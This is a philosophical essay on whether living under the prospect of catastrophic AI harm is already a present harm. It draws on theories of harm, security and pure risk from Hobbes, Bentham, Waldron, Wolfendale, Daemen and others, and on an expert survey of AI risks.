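# Whether living under the prospect of catastrophic AI harm is itself a present harm

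## What the question is and the terms it needs

Catastrophic AI harm means death or lasting loss on a mass scale, up to human extinction, caused by AI systems or their misuse. Many researchers and some of the companies that build these systems think such a catastrophe is possible, and most of the debate is about how likely it is and how to prevent it. A separate question in the ethics of risk is whether people who live under that possibility have already lost something, even if the catastrophe never comes. Philosophers have discussed the general form of this question for decades, often using examples from medicine and road traffic.

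Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, imagines three women, Ava, Bao and Carol, whose lives have been equivalent until their thirtieth birthdays, when each has a heart scan. Ava's scan shows a congenital defect with a 30 percent chance of suddenly killing her in any given year, and she is told immediately. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and tells her that her heart is healthy, so nobody knows about it. Carol's heart is healthy, and she is told so. For the next ten years the three make the same choices and have the same successes and failures. At forty, all three die in a car accident. The defect never caused Ava or Bao any physical trouble, which was very lucky, since fewer than 3 in 100 people would survive ten years at that risk (0.7 to the tenth power is about 0.028).

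Who was worse off? Ava is the easy case, at least if she was afraid. Bao is the hard one. Some philosophers hold that her life was exactly as good as Carol's, since the defect changed neither what happened to her nor how any of it felt. Others hold that it was worse, because for ten years it could have ended at any moment. As Herington observes, many people who had to choose between the two lives would take Carol's, even knowing that both would feel the same from the inside. (His own conclusion is that Bao lost nothing.)

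A person's security in some good, such as health, clean water or a certain income, is the probability that she will enjoy at least that much of it. Herington points out that this probability can be understood in two ways, and that people also use "security" for a feeling. *Fact-relative security* is the objective probability that she will go on enjoying the good. *Belief-relative security* is the probability she assigns to it. *Affective security* is a feeling of calm assurance, which is distinct from the belief that one is safe. Carol has all three kinds. Bao believes that he is safe and feels safe, but lacks fact-relative security. Ava lacks fact-relative and belief-relative security, and presumably affective security too, though that doesn't follow from the other two. People with anxiety disorders can believe that they are safe without feeling calm. Herington gives the opposite example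 of an undocumented migrant who takes medication for anxiety and feels calm while knowing that her home and job are precarious.

Fact-relative security presupposes that the future is to some extent open, a complication that will matter for AI. If, on Bao's thirtieth birthday, the state of the world and the laws of nature had already settled that a car would kill her at forty, then the objective chance that her heart would kill her first was zero, and she was never insecure in this sense. Herington thinks there is good reason to treat the future as open, and he also allows objective probability to be read as the probability an idealised observer would assign. Either way, the term needs some defence before anyone can use it to describe what Bao lacked.

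The time of judgement matters too. At thirty, before anyone knows how things will turn out, there is strong reason to prefer Carol's prospects to Bao's. Nobody in the debate disputes this *ex ante* judgement. The dispute is over the *ex post* judgement, made at forty with the outcome known, about whether Bao's life was in fact worse than Carol's. Some of the intuition that Bao was worse off probably comes from confusing the two judgements, since a sensible person picks the healthy heart. It is hard to believe that all of it does, because people tend to keep the preference even when assured that the two lives will feel identical.

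Bao's risk is a *pure risk*, which Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, defines as a risk that does not lead to the harmful event and that the potential victim doesn't know about. His example is also a woman with a hidden heart condition that severe stress could make fatal. She never experiences such stress and never learns of the condition. Ava's risk would also be pure if she didn't know about it. Pure risks are useful to theorists because they involve neither injury nor fear, so if Bao still lost something, the risk itself must account for it.

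### Harm and wrong

Whether a loss of that sort counts as harm depends on what harm is. Much of the modern discussion starts from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, which Cohen (2018) sets out and defends in *Harm*. In Feinberg's basic sense, a person is harmed when something thwarts or sets back one of her interests, where an interest is a stake she has in how something goes. A setback need not be painful. In Cohen's example, a man would have received an unexpected raise if a colleague had not prevented it, and his interests are worse served even though he feels no pain. So ignorance alone does not show that Bao escaped harm. Bao's case is harder, though, because the man missed out on actual money, while Bao's only loss was a lower chance of a good outcome.

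The main rival definition is comparative: an event harms a person overall if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this formally, saying that an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur than she is as a result of it. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, calls this the more traditional view and distinguishes overall harm from harm in some respect, which addresses a standard puzzle. In the puzzle, a taxi driver carelessly breaks his passenger's leg, the passenger misses a flight, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The injury left the passenger worse off with respect to his leg but far better off overall.

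These definitions overlap more than they compete, because any setback has to be measured from some starting point. Perry's *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) compares two. Feinberg favoured the counterfactual test, which uses how things would have gone without the act, while Perry prefers to use how things stood before it. An act can be harmful on either test but not on the other. Suppose a gang abducts a contestant on her way to a beauty pageant that she would have won, with a prize of a million dollars. According to Feinberg, she is no worse off than she was that morning, but much worse off than she would have been. In an old Wisconsin case, two separate fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The owner is plainly worse off than before, but on the counterfactual test the person who started one of the fires can reply that he harmed nobody, because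 the house would have burned anyway.

The second case bears on AI. If several companies are racing to build the same dangerous system, each can argue that its release leaves nobody worse off, since a rival would have released something just as dangerous. This argument works only if the rival's system would have replaced the company's and brought the same risk, and an additional developer may well add to the total risk. Even so, a counterfactual test for harm gives each company an excuse that a historical test does not.

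Neither test settles Bao's case. She was born with her heart defect, so by the historical test it did not make her worse off. The result of the counterfactual test depends on whether safety from a danger that never struck is itself part of a person's good. If it is, she was worse off for ten years than she would have been without the defect; if not, the two lives were equally good. Deciding whether there was harm therefore requires deciding what people have an interest in.

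Feinberg also recognised a sense of "harm" in which harming someone is much the same as wronging her or treating her unjustly. He was interested in what the word means in the harm principle, John Stuart Mill's rule that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Feinberg held that "harm" in this principle covers only setbacks to interests that are also wrongs, and Cohen follows him. Perry objects to building wrongdoing into the definition. He argues that a person who damages another's interests harms her whether or not he was at fault, and that fault bears on blame or liability. Perry's usage is more convenient here. *Harm* can then mean a setback to interests and *wrong* a breach of what one person owes another, which leaves open whether exposure to a risk is one, both or neither.

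A setback and a wrong can occur separately. Feinberg's example of a setback without a wrong is a person so frail that a sneeze could knock him over, but who has no claim that other people stop sneezing. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey 2017) discusses Arthur Ripstein's example of a wrong without a setback. A stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, using burglary keys that do not damage the lock, and naps in your bed. He wears clean, lint-free pajamas and a hairnet, and leaves no trace. By any ordinary understanding he has not harmed you, but hardly anyone doubts that he has wronged you.

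Ava and Bao have nobody to complain about except the laboratory. Feinberg noted that bad luck and impersonal nature can defeat a person's interests, but that only human beings can invade them. Herington chose a natural defect because imposing a risk on someone plausibly wrongs her through disrespect, even if no harm follows, and he did not want that judgement to affect the judgement about her well-being. This isolates the question of well-being, but it also makes the example less like the AI case, where the danger comes from other people's decisions.

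The subject therefore divides into three questions. Is there a present loss, something that exposed people lack now and would otherwise have? Is exposure a harm to them, a wrong to them, or both? And must those who decide whether to deploy an AI system take it into account? Answering one question does not settle the others. If exposure resembles the nap in the stranger's bed, it is a wrong that involves no loss, and a decision-maker might have to treat it as a limit on what she may do rather than weighing it against the system's benefits. There might also be a real loss, such as widespread anxiety, that is too small compared with a system's benefits to change any decision.

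### The AI case

*Exposure* to catastrophic AI harm means being someone the catastrophe would harm if it happened, whether or not one knows it. A farmer who has never heard of AI can be exposed, as Bao was. This exposure comes mainly from the acts of developers who build and release AI systems, people who misuse them, and governments that set or fail to set rules. Such an act is a *risk imposition* when it raises the probability that someone else suffers harm.

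*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey meant to quantify the danger of AI, one kind of risk at a time. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, and 214 of them completed every round. Experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

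The panel rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and gave the public at most moderate responsibility for dealing with them. It assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It also judged the developers moderately to highly vulnerable, though Saeri and colleagues attribute this largely to liability, damaged reputations and regulation.

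To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years. The published figures are the average number of points given to the catastrophic level. If organisations and governments continued as they were, the panel gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic results. The figure for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0 percent, and 18 of the 24 risks were at 10 percent or more. With what the survey called pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations, the two highest figures fell to 12 percent, and none of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

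These numbers need careful reading because "catastrophic" covered ten areas of harm, each with its own threshold. More than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence qualified, but so did a financial loss of 100 billion dollars or a global loss of privacy. False or misleading information scored 12.8 percent, and it is unlikely that every expert behind that figure had a million deaths in mind. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different ones in mind. Some of the outcomes they counted, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, are catastrophic AI harms in the sense used here, but a large, recoverable financial loss is not.

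The averages also conceal disagreement, which Saeri and colleagues report was widest over this top level. A mean of 21 could come from a panel whose members all said about 21, or from one where a fifth said 90 and the rest said 4. The 24 figures also can't be added up, since one event could fall under several headings. Selection may push the numbers up too. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and past research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but those estimates concerned a far worse event, with a threshold of 800 million deaths in one tournament, so differences of opinion explain only part of the gap.

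The probability of a catastrophe does not by itself determine how secure any one person is, because that also depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. A 21.5 percent chance of an event that kills one million of the world's roughly eight billion people would give a person picked at random about a 1 in 37,000 chance of dying in it. If the event were human extinction, that person's chance would be 21.5 percent. So even if people agreed on the probability of "catastrophe," they would not know from that figure whether the typical exposed person is in anything like Ava's position.

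The main difference between Ava's case and the AI case is that there is no agreed probability of harm from AI. Ava's 30 percent is part of the story, but a real cardiologist could estimate such a number from the records of earlier patients. No such record exists for several of the gravest AI risks, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and they describe their results as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Their survey is therefore good evidence about the belief-relative security of a group of specialists, but much weaker evidence about anyone's fact-relative security. Someone who lies awake over AI may be in Ava's position, or may be like a healthy woman who wrongly thinks her heart is failing. Someone who never thinks about AI may be in Bao's position or Carol's, and at present there is no way to test which.

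## Security as a good that a threat can take away

Herington's conclusion that Bao lost nothing conflicts with an old idea in political philosophy that security is a good people hold now, like health or money, and that a threat can take it away before any injury happens. If so, people threatened by catastrophic AI harm may already have lost something, even if the catastrophe never comes.

### Hobbes and Bentham

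In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes says that people without a government strong enough to keep the peace would be in a condition of war, even through long periods without fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which consists in a tendency to rain over many days rather than in a shower or two. War likewise consists in a "known disposition" to fight, for as long as people have no assurance to the contrary.

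Insecurity does much of its damage by stopping people from farming, building or trading by sea, because they can't count on keeping what their work produces. Hobbes thinks the worst part is "continuall feare, and danger of violent death", so he counts both the fear and the danger as harms.

His argument requires that the disposition be known, though, since a planned raid that the villagers had never heard of would not stop them planting. The disposition must also be bad enough. Hobbes observed that kings always face one another like gladiators, with forts and guns on their borders and spies in each other's countries. He called this a posture of war too, but he thought it spared ordinary people the misery because the kings kept their subjects' industry going. Most people exposed to the risk of AI catastrophe still go to work and save for old age, so they look more like those subjects than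 like the villagers.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, gave an argument that fits settled societies better. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he argued that humans, unlike animals, feel pleasure and pain by anticipation, so they need protection from actual loss and, as far as possible, a guarantee against future loss. He called this habit of looking ahead "expectation" and thought people need it to form any general plan of conduct. He was mainly defending property law. When insecurity gets bad enough, he argued, the fear of loss stops people from enjoying what they still have, and they wear themselves out with precautions that may fail anyway.

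In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham divided the wider mischief of a harmful act into *alarm*, the pain of expecting to suffer something similar, and *danger*, the chance of actually suffering it. After a robbery on a country road, every traveller there faces danger, but only those who have heard about the robbery feel alarm. Alarm is a present evil because it is painful. Danger is harder for Bentham to count as one, since he held that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, and a danger that nobody feels and that never leads to harm causes no pain.

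### Waldron on safety and assurance

After the attacks of September 2001, politicians and commentators often spoke of trading liberty for security. Waldron (2012), in *Safety and Security*, complains that people who talk this way think carefully about what liberty means but almost never ask what security means. The simplest answer is what he calls the *pure safety conception*, which says that a person is secure to the extent that she is alive, unharmed and in no danger of death or injury. She becomes more secure as the probability of death or injury falls. This is close to fact-relative security, but it covers only death and injury.

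Waldron thinks the pure safety conception leaves too much out. People who stayed alive by cowering in sealed rooms would be safe, but hardly anyone would call them secure. They would also lack security if they could still shop and go to school but had to give up hope of a career or a family. So security has to cover what he calls a *mode of life*, meaning people's daily routines and their reasonable aspirations. It protects what people have built up in pursuing those aspirations, but doesn't guarantee that the aspirations will succeed.

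Waldron also includes fear in his account of security, because he thinks being afraid is part of being insecure. Fear doesn't reliably follow the probability of harm, so reducing it is a separate task from reducing danger. He admits that including fear creates a problem. Suppose that Americans in 2006 feared terrorism as much as would have been reasonable in Israel. Their government would seem condescending if it refused to act on that fear, but acting on it might harm others, for instance if only locking up young Muslim men would calm the majority. Defining security as safety alone would avoid the problem, but Waldron refuses to do so because he sees no guarantee that security is a morally simple concept.

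His point about *assurance* matters most for exposure. Many of the things people want to do with their lives take years, so they need to know in advance that they will be safe. Someone who survives a long period of terror by luck will be thankful, but she couldn't have relied on surviving when she made her plans. If assurance is the good, then surviving a dangerous decade does not restore the assurance she lacked during it. This would turn the *ex ante* preference for Carol's life into an *ex post* judgement that Bao's was worse.

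Waldron also suggests that security may be less a separate possession than a way of having other things. A person can enjoy her health, her home or her religious freedom securely or insecurely. This is the best available answer to what Bao had less of. He was healthy enough for ten years, but he held his health insecurely. A sceptic can reply that "holding health insecurely" just means having a high chance of losing it, and nobody denied that Bao had a high chance of losing his.

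The philosopher Henry Shue made a stronger claim about rights in *Basic Rights* (1980), arguing that a person really enjoys a right only when her society guarantees it against standard threats. If thugs beat up anyone who attends a political meeting, a citizen who is legally free to attend doesn't have much of a right to do so, even if the thugs have never touched her. Shue's claim doesn't depend on fear or injury, so it applies even to people who have never noticed the threat. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) considers whether security is therefore a precondition for enjoying any right at all.

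Waldron is cautious about how much follows from it. In the 2012 chapter he points out that it would be perverse to spend everything on a condition for enjoying rights and nothing on the rights themselves, and he allows that people may sometimes enjoy a value precariously. If they can, Shue's claim needs softening, because people under threat would still enjoy their right to life, though less fully than if it were guaranteed.

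Waldron's last addition concerns distribution. Hobbes thought a ruler had done his duty if he looked after the welfare of as many subjects as possible for as long as possible. But measures that protect most people can endanger a few, and Waldron asks whether everyone might have a claim to some minimum. Economists treat national defence as a *public good*, which a government can't supply to some citizens and withhold from others. Waldron finds that security only partly fits this description, since poor people in Israel who had to travel by bus faced more danger from bombs than other Israelis did. Preventing human extinction would be an almost perfect public good. Protection from smaller AI catastrophes might not be, since an attack on a country's hospitals would mostly hurt people who were already ill. And if a system helped doctors cure some patients while exposing everyone to catastrophe,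 a single figure for society's security wouldn't show who had gained and who had lost.

### Moral security

Wolfendale, in *Moral Security* (2017), sorts existing theories of security into pure safety accounts, freedom from fear accounts and assurance accounts, and counts Waldron's as an assurance account. Her example of a freedom from fear account is Emma Rothschild's definition of security as "freedom from the prospect, and therefore the fear, of personal violation". Rothschild's definition is unusually close to the present question because, read literally, it means that a bad prospect is enough to end security.

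Wolfendale accepts that feeling insecure is one way of being insecure, but she concludes that governments should put actual safety first and try to bring people's feelings into line with it. Media and politicians can easily raise fear of an unlikely danger, and precautions can spread it. If a man puts bars on his windows, his neighbour is more likely to do the same, though there are no more burglars than before. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson call such cases "precautionary excesses". Money spent on calming people may also leave less for dealing with a worse danger. Her reasoning should apply to calm as well as to fear. If a company or a government can frighten people about a small risk, it can presumably also reassure them about a large one without making them any safer.

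Wolfendale's own proposal adds moral security, which she thinks all three kinds of account miss. A person has *objective moral security* when other people and the institutions of her society in fact treat her interests and welfare as morally important, and *subjective moral security* when she believes that they do. If courts give light sentences for sexual assault, women who have never been assaulted can learn from this how the courts would treat them if they were. Wolfendale counts this as a loss to all of them, though she allows that a woman can lack objective moral security without knowing it.

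This could apply to people whom AI developers expose to catastrophe without asking them. One could object that the developers haven't singled these people out, since they and their own families are exposed too. Wolfendale offers an answer when she discusses a state that treats every citizen as a moral inferior. Each citizen would have moral security relative to the others, but none would have it absolutely, because the state would not properly recognize anyone's basic interests. Equal exposure therefore does not show that anyone's interests have been properly recognized.

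Exposure to a risk does not prove disregard either. Whether a developer has disregarded people's interests depends on how it reached its decision, what precautions it took, and whether the law would hold it to account. A developer that takes everyone's interests seriously could still impose a larger risk than one that ignores them. Moral security can therefore rise or fall while the danger stays the same. Ava and Bao lost none of it through their heart defects, because nature has no attitude towards anybody. So Wolfendale identifies a possible present loss in the AI case, but the loss comes from how people treat one another and not from the exposure itself. This is close to the idea that exposure is a wrong rather than a harm.

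### Security as sureness

Daemen (2022), in *Being Sure and Living Well*, starts from Herington's distinction between the facts, a person's beliefs and her feelings, but changes the definitions. She defines security as the top of the probability scale rather than as a probability, since a probability can also be zero. *Fact-security* is the fact that a person is bound to go on enjoying some good, *belief-security* is her belief that she will, and *emotion-security* is the absence of fear. Each comes in degrees. Full security, which Daemen calls *security as sureness*, requires all three. Someone whose employer is about to renew her contract, but who doesn't know this and worries about losing her job, is not fully secure in it.

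In her later thesis, *Just to be sure?*, Daemen (2024) distinguishes the factual, cognitive and emotional aspects of security, and requires more of the last two, which must be connected to the facts. Suppose a landlord plans to keep letting a home to his tenant. She believes she can stay, and isn't afraid of losing the home, because she knows about his plans. If her belief or her calm had a source unconnected with the facts, it would not count towards her security.

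Daemen holds that fact-security does not by itself make anyone better off today. If a woman is bound to have a nice house next year, the house itself will improve her life, and only once she has it. Fact-security mainly makes it likely that she will flourish later. This conclusion is awkward for anyone who thinks that exposure to a threat takes away a present good.

Believing and feeling that one is safe have more effect in the present. A person who believes she is safe doesn't waste effort on protecting herself. Daemen borrows an example from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit of someone so worried about being attacked in the street that she always takes taxis, which cost money, or stays at home and misses opportunities. Fear can also make it hard to sleep or concentrate. But belief-security is fully beneficial only when the belief is correct. A man who is confident of lifelong health and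 buys no insurance may regret it when he falls ill. Fear can also be useful because it helps people react in time, so someone about to meet a robber may be better off a little frightened. Fear is less clearly useful to a private person exposed to an AI catastrophe, who can't run away from it and can usually do little to stop it except put pressure on decision-makers.

### What the unworried and the afraid have lost

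Take two neighbours, Lena and Omar, who are equally exposed to catastrophic AI harm. Suppose that the danger is real and large, but that the catastrophe never comes. Lena has never looked into the matter, is sure that AI will not hurt her, and feels no fear. Omar thinks it may well kill him. He sleeps badly and has decided not to have children. The accounts give these verdicts on what each of them has lost:

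| Account | Lena, unworried | Omar, afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham | Freedom from danger | Freedom from danger and from alarm |
| Pure safety | Part of her chance of staying alive and unhurt | The same as Lena |
| Freedom from fear | Nothing, unless a bad prospect alone is enough | His calm |
| Assurance | Any guarantee behind her plans | The guarantee, his confidence, and the family life he had hoped for |
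| Guaranteed rights (Shue) | Full enjoyment of her right to life | The same as Lena |
| Moral security | Recognition of her interests, if those in charge disregard them | The same, and his belief that he matters, if he thinks they disregard him |
| Security as sureness | The factual aspect, and on the 2024 version all three | All three aspects |

Omar's losses are easy to believe in because he would notice most of them. Even if the danger turned out to be imaginary, he would still have slept badly and still have no children. This leaves open whether the exposure itself caused these losses or only his knowledge of it did.

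Lena is the hard case because an assurance account's verdict on her depends on what "assurance" means. If it means a state of mind, she has plenty and has lost nothing. It can also mean an external guarantee, such as a working system of law. Bentham used this second meaning when he wrote that he could count on keeping his property only because the law promised it to him. Waldron uses both meanings. The argument that Lena has lost something relies on the second. She is saving for retirement and planning for grandchildren as if someone had made the future safe enough for those plans, but no one has done so.

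Daemen suggests that a true belief that one will enjoy a good may be worth more in itself than a false one, even if the believer never acts on it, though she expects some readers to disagree. This doesn't show that Lena is worse off than someone whose confidence is well placed, because the catastrophe never comes and her belief that AI will not hurt her is therefore true. She was lucky to be right, so the comparison has to rest on whether her belief was justified, which Daemen sets aside in her article. Her thesis handles this case better, because it requires belief and calm to rest on awareness of the facts, and Lena's rest on ignorance. By that standard Lena was never secure, although it would take a further argument to show that her life went worse as a result.

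So on every account in the table except freedom from fear, Lena lacks something, whether a probability, a guarantee, a form of recognition or a good reason for her confidence. None of these affects how her days go. Anyone who thinks that only experiences can make a life better or worse will deny that she has lost anything, and nothing in Waldron, Shue, Wolfendale or Daemen would compel that person to change their mind.

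### Which threats count

If every chance of death destroyed security, nobody would ever have had security, and AI could not have taken it away. Hobbes noticed that people who live under laws and armed officers still lock their doors at night and lock their chests against their children and servants. Anyone who holds that the threat of AI catastrophe takes away security has to explain why an ordinary risk, such as a house fire, does not, or accept that both do.

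One reply is that security comes in degrees, so a new danger reduces it by as much as it raises the total risk. This view is consistent, but it makes the size of the loss depend on risk estimates that nobody can agree on. Even a one-in-five chance, over five years, of an event that killed a million people worldwide would add little to each person's ordinary risk of dying in that time, but the same chance of human extinction would greatly reduce the security of almost everyone alive.

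Shue asked societies to guarantee rights only against standard threats, meaning ordinary and serious threats that they can do something about. AI catastrophe is plainly serious, and it seems at least partly preventable, since the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought that affordable measures would make it less likely. It isn't ordinary, because nothing like it has happened. Still, it would be strange for a society to owe its members protection from burglars but not from a foreseeable disaster merely because the disaster would be the first of its kind.

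The philosopher Stephen John, whose definition Wolfendale quotes, draws the line differently. On his account, a person has complete physical security only if she has warrant to believe that she will keep her normal physical functioning "across the range of plausible futures", and the belief would be true. This excludes far-fetched dangers, but the optimists and the pessimists disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is among the plausible futures.

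Waldron's description of how societies deal with routine trouble suggests a better answer. Fires, crimes, accidents and natural threats happen all the time, and people have fire brigades, hospitals, police and courts to handle them. People's assurance in normal times depends on these institutions existing and working, not on the absence of danger. On this approach, the risk of a house fire leaves a person's security mostly intact because someone will come if she calls. A danger takes security away when no institution can cope with it, and the loss can be considerable even if the danger is no more likely than a fire.

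For AI, this shifts attention from the disputed probability of catastrophe to whether anyone can find a dangerous system before its release and contain it afterwards, which is easier to check. The test is imperfect, because people had no defence against a large asteroid for most of history, and it sounds wrong to conclude that a medieval farmer had lost his security to asteroids. Presumably the danger also has to be likely enough for a sensible society to prepare for it. Probability then matters only as a threshold, and people who disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent or 20 could still agree that it is high enough.

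### Enemies and accidents

Most of these theories were developed with violence in mind. Hobbes was thinking of attackers, Waldron of terrorists, and Wolfendale mainly of violence against women and minorities. An AI catastrophe might begin with an attack, such as someone using an AI system to build a weapon, and then the theories apply without changes. It might also begin with a system doing something its developers never intended, and it is less obvious that a theory of security against enemies is useful in that case.

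The threat of AI harm differs from the threat of human attack. Wolfendale notes that people often fear malevolent harm more than accidents, even when accidents are more likely, and that being hurt on purpose tends to be more distressing. She argues that this is because an attacker shows his victim that he doesn't think she matters, which destroys an everyday trust in other people's goodwill. She learns nothing like this from being hurt by a malfunctioning machine. Hobbes's account of security doesn't fully apply to AI either. As Waldron reports, Hobbes thought a man could consider himself secure when he could foresee no violence except from people whom the sovereign's power could deter. Threats of punishment may have no effect on an AI system, though they can still deter the company that built it.

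Much of the theory still applies when nobody intends harm, however. Waldron lists fires and accidents among the dangers that a society's institutions must handle if its members are to feel assured. Daemen's examples include jobs, homes and the weather, and a person can stop being sure of any of them without anyone's ill will. Moral security can also be lost through carelessness, when a society fails to give a person's interests their proper weight. A company that releases a system after skimping on safety tests gives her some evidence of such a failure. Lawyers already think of physical security in this broader way. Geistfeld, in *The Tort Entitlement to Physical Security as the Distributive Basis*, treats it as protection from the risk that other people's conduct will physically harm someone, which government provides through a combination of regulation, criminal law and tort law (the law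 of civil claims for injury). A developer's decision to release a system is conduct of that kind, even if any harm that follows is accidental.

Geistfeld adds that, for legal purposes, what a person has lost depends on what she was entitled to. In the moral argument, loss similarly depends on what her situation is compared with, and the choice of comparison matters more as time passes. People who grew up before anyone built dangerous AI systems can say they once had security from such systems and no longer do, but a child born this year has never had it. The historical test for harm compares her situation with how things stood before, so by that test the existing danger has taken nothing from her. To call her lack of security a loss, one has to compare her life either with what it would have been had developers acted differently or with a level of protection she was owed from the start.

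## Whether an unknown risk that never comes true harms anyone

Lena is at risk of catastrophic AI harm and never thinks about it. On most theories of security she lacks something, but it doesn't follow that her life is going worse. Moral and legal philosophers have long disputed whether such a risk makes a life worse, usually by discussing pure risks, which involve neither injury nor fear.

Bowen's *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (2022) starts with a case in which a housemate enters a sleeping woman's room, points a revolver at her and plays a round of Russian roulette. No bullet fires, the housemate never does it again, and the woman never finds out. If she had found out, she might have bought a lock or moved out, which would have been a real burden. Bowen expects everyone to agree that the housemate's act matters morally, but it is much less clear that the woman is worse off than if the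 housemate had left her alone.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe uses the name *Risk Harm Thesis* for the claim that imposing a risk of harm on someone can itself harm her. He rejects the thesis but thinks much depends on whether it is true. Some philosophers hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and without the thesis they would struggle to explain what was bad about the housemate's game. Bowen adds that the thesis would make other theories easier to apply. For instance, many people think a defender may use only as much force as the harm she is preventing would justify. If the chamber was going to be empty and risk is not a harm, a defender would have had no harm to prevent.

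This explains why people would like the Risk Harm Thesis to be true, but it is not evidence for it. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) uses the name *Harm View* for a stronger claim, that when imposing a pure risk is wrong, it is wrong because the risk is harmful. Someone could accept the Risk Harm Thesis and still reject the Harm View.

### Wanting not to be at risk

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposure to risk is itself a harm. As Rowe describes her argument, people prefer not to be exposed to a risk of harm, other things being equal. Thwarting someone's preference makes her worse off, so imposing an unwanted risk on her lowers her welfare immediately, whatever happens later. Finkelstein thinks only objective risks do this.

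She also argues that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, because people prefer having it to not having it. By this reasoning, a lottery ticket benefits its owner even if it loses. Anyone who says that an AI system harmed people by giving them a chance of dying, though nobody died, should also say that it benefited them if it gave them a chance of a cure for cancer, though no cure came. So the thesis doesn't automatically favour people who object to a risky system.

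Critics have asked which preferences Finkelstein means. Perry objected that if she means the ones people actually have, somebody might prefer the riskier situation. Bowen doesn't think this is a problem, since anyone who believes that welfare consists in getting what one wants already accepts that welfare varies with what people want. The more serious problem is that people often want things that are bad for them because they don't know the facts. In one of Bowen's examples, a man wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries.

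The usual repair is to ask what the person would want if she knew all the facts. But then, as the legal philosopher John Oberdiek put it, "risk just disappears". If she knew that the harm was coming, she would want to avoid the harm, and if she knew that it wasn't, she would have nothing to avoid. Bowen replies that a person can know all about her situation before the event without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose the cherry allergy causes a reaction half the time. A man who knows this, but doesn't know what today's slice will do, still has good reason to leave it alone. (If the world is deterministic, complete knowledge of the present would reveal the future too, so Bowen suggests settling for a reasonable amount of information.)

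This would extend Finkelstein's argument to people unaware of a risk. Lena has no opinion about AI risk, but if someone explained it to her, she would presumably prefer not to face it.

Bowen's own objection may persuade even readers who agree that thwarted desires are bad for people. He distinguishes wanting something for its own sake from wanting it only as a means. In an example he takes from Chris Heathwood, Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes, so the snow does him no good even though he got what he wanted. Or suppose someone wants an apple that is out of reach, so she also comes to want a ladder, and finds one. She has satisfied one more desire than if the apple had hung lower, but her life is no better.

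Bowen thinks that people want to avoid risks only as a means of avoiding harm. They want to avoid a risk of electrocution, for example, because they want to avoid electrocution. He imagines someone who is indifferent between escaping an injury and suffering it with full compensation, including for her anxiety. It would be odd for her to still mind the risk of that injury. If people want safety only as a means, then thwarting that desire doesn't harm them when the injury never happens.

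Some people may want safety for its own sake. Herington observed that many would still choose Carol's healthy heart over Bao's defective one after hearing that the two lives would feel the same. This is some evidence of such a desire, though it could also reflect a habit of choosing the safer option. Bowen accepts that some people may have this unusual desire, but replies that the risk would then harm only them. The housemate's game matters just as much even if the sleeper wants to be safe for ordinary reasons.

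Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based account, while admitting that it is "widely unpopular". Zhou claims only that people exposed to *unwanted* risks can suffer harm, which answers the worry about those who like danger. But it is unclear whether a risk can be unwanted by someone who has never heard of it. If the person must actually have an attitude towards the risk, Lena has lost nothing. If she only needs to be someone who would object if told, then nearly everybody exposed to a serious risk has lost something. Bowen's objection applies on either reading, so a defender has to show that an unmet desire for safety can matter even when the risk never comes true.

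### Fewer safe options

Oberdiek rejects Finkelstein's appeal to preferences but agrees with her that risk can harm. In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), he argues that imposing a risk on someone affects their interest in autonomy. He builds on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people are autonomous only if they have enough acceptable options. If somebody lays a trap on a path, walking there stops being an acceptable option, even for people who don't know about the trap and never go that way. Oberdiek thinks other risks close off options in the same way.

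Oberdiek gives the example of a bullet that whizzes just past the head of someone who never notices it (quoted in Placani 2017, *When the Risk of Harm Harms*). She was not free to move safely, because one step to the left would have killed her. Oberdiek concludes that she had less autonomy at that moment. He calls this loss *nonmaterial* because it affects neither her body nor her experience.

Placani doubts that the shot was wrong because it took away the option of stepping left. Someone who survived a murder attempt would probably complain that somebody tried to kill her, not that she lost an option. Placani also imagines a gunman firing at a person in a coma, who has no options to lose. It would be strange if this made the shot less objectionable.

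Bowen makes the same point with babies, people in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease, and the sleeping woman in his own example, who wasn't choosing anything when the housemate pulled the trigger. A bullet would have ended all her future choices, but a risk of losing them is different from losing them, and each choice she goes on to make is as free as it would otherwise have been.

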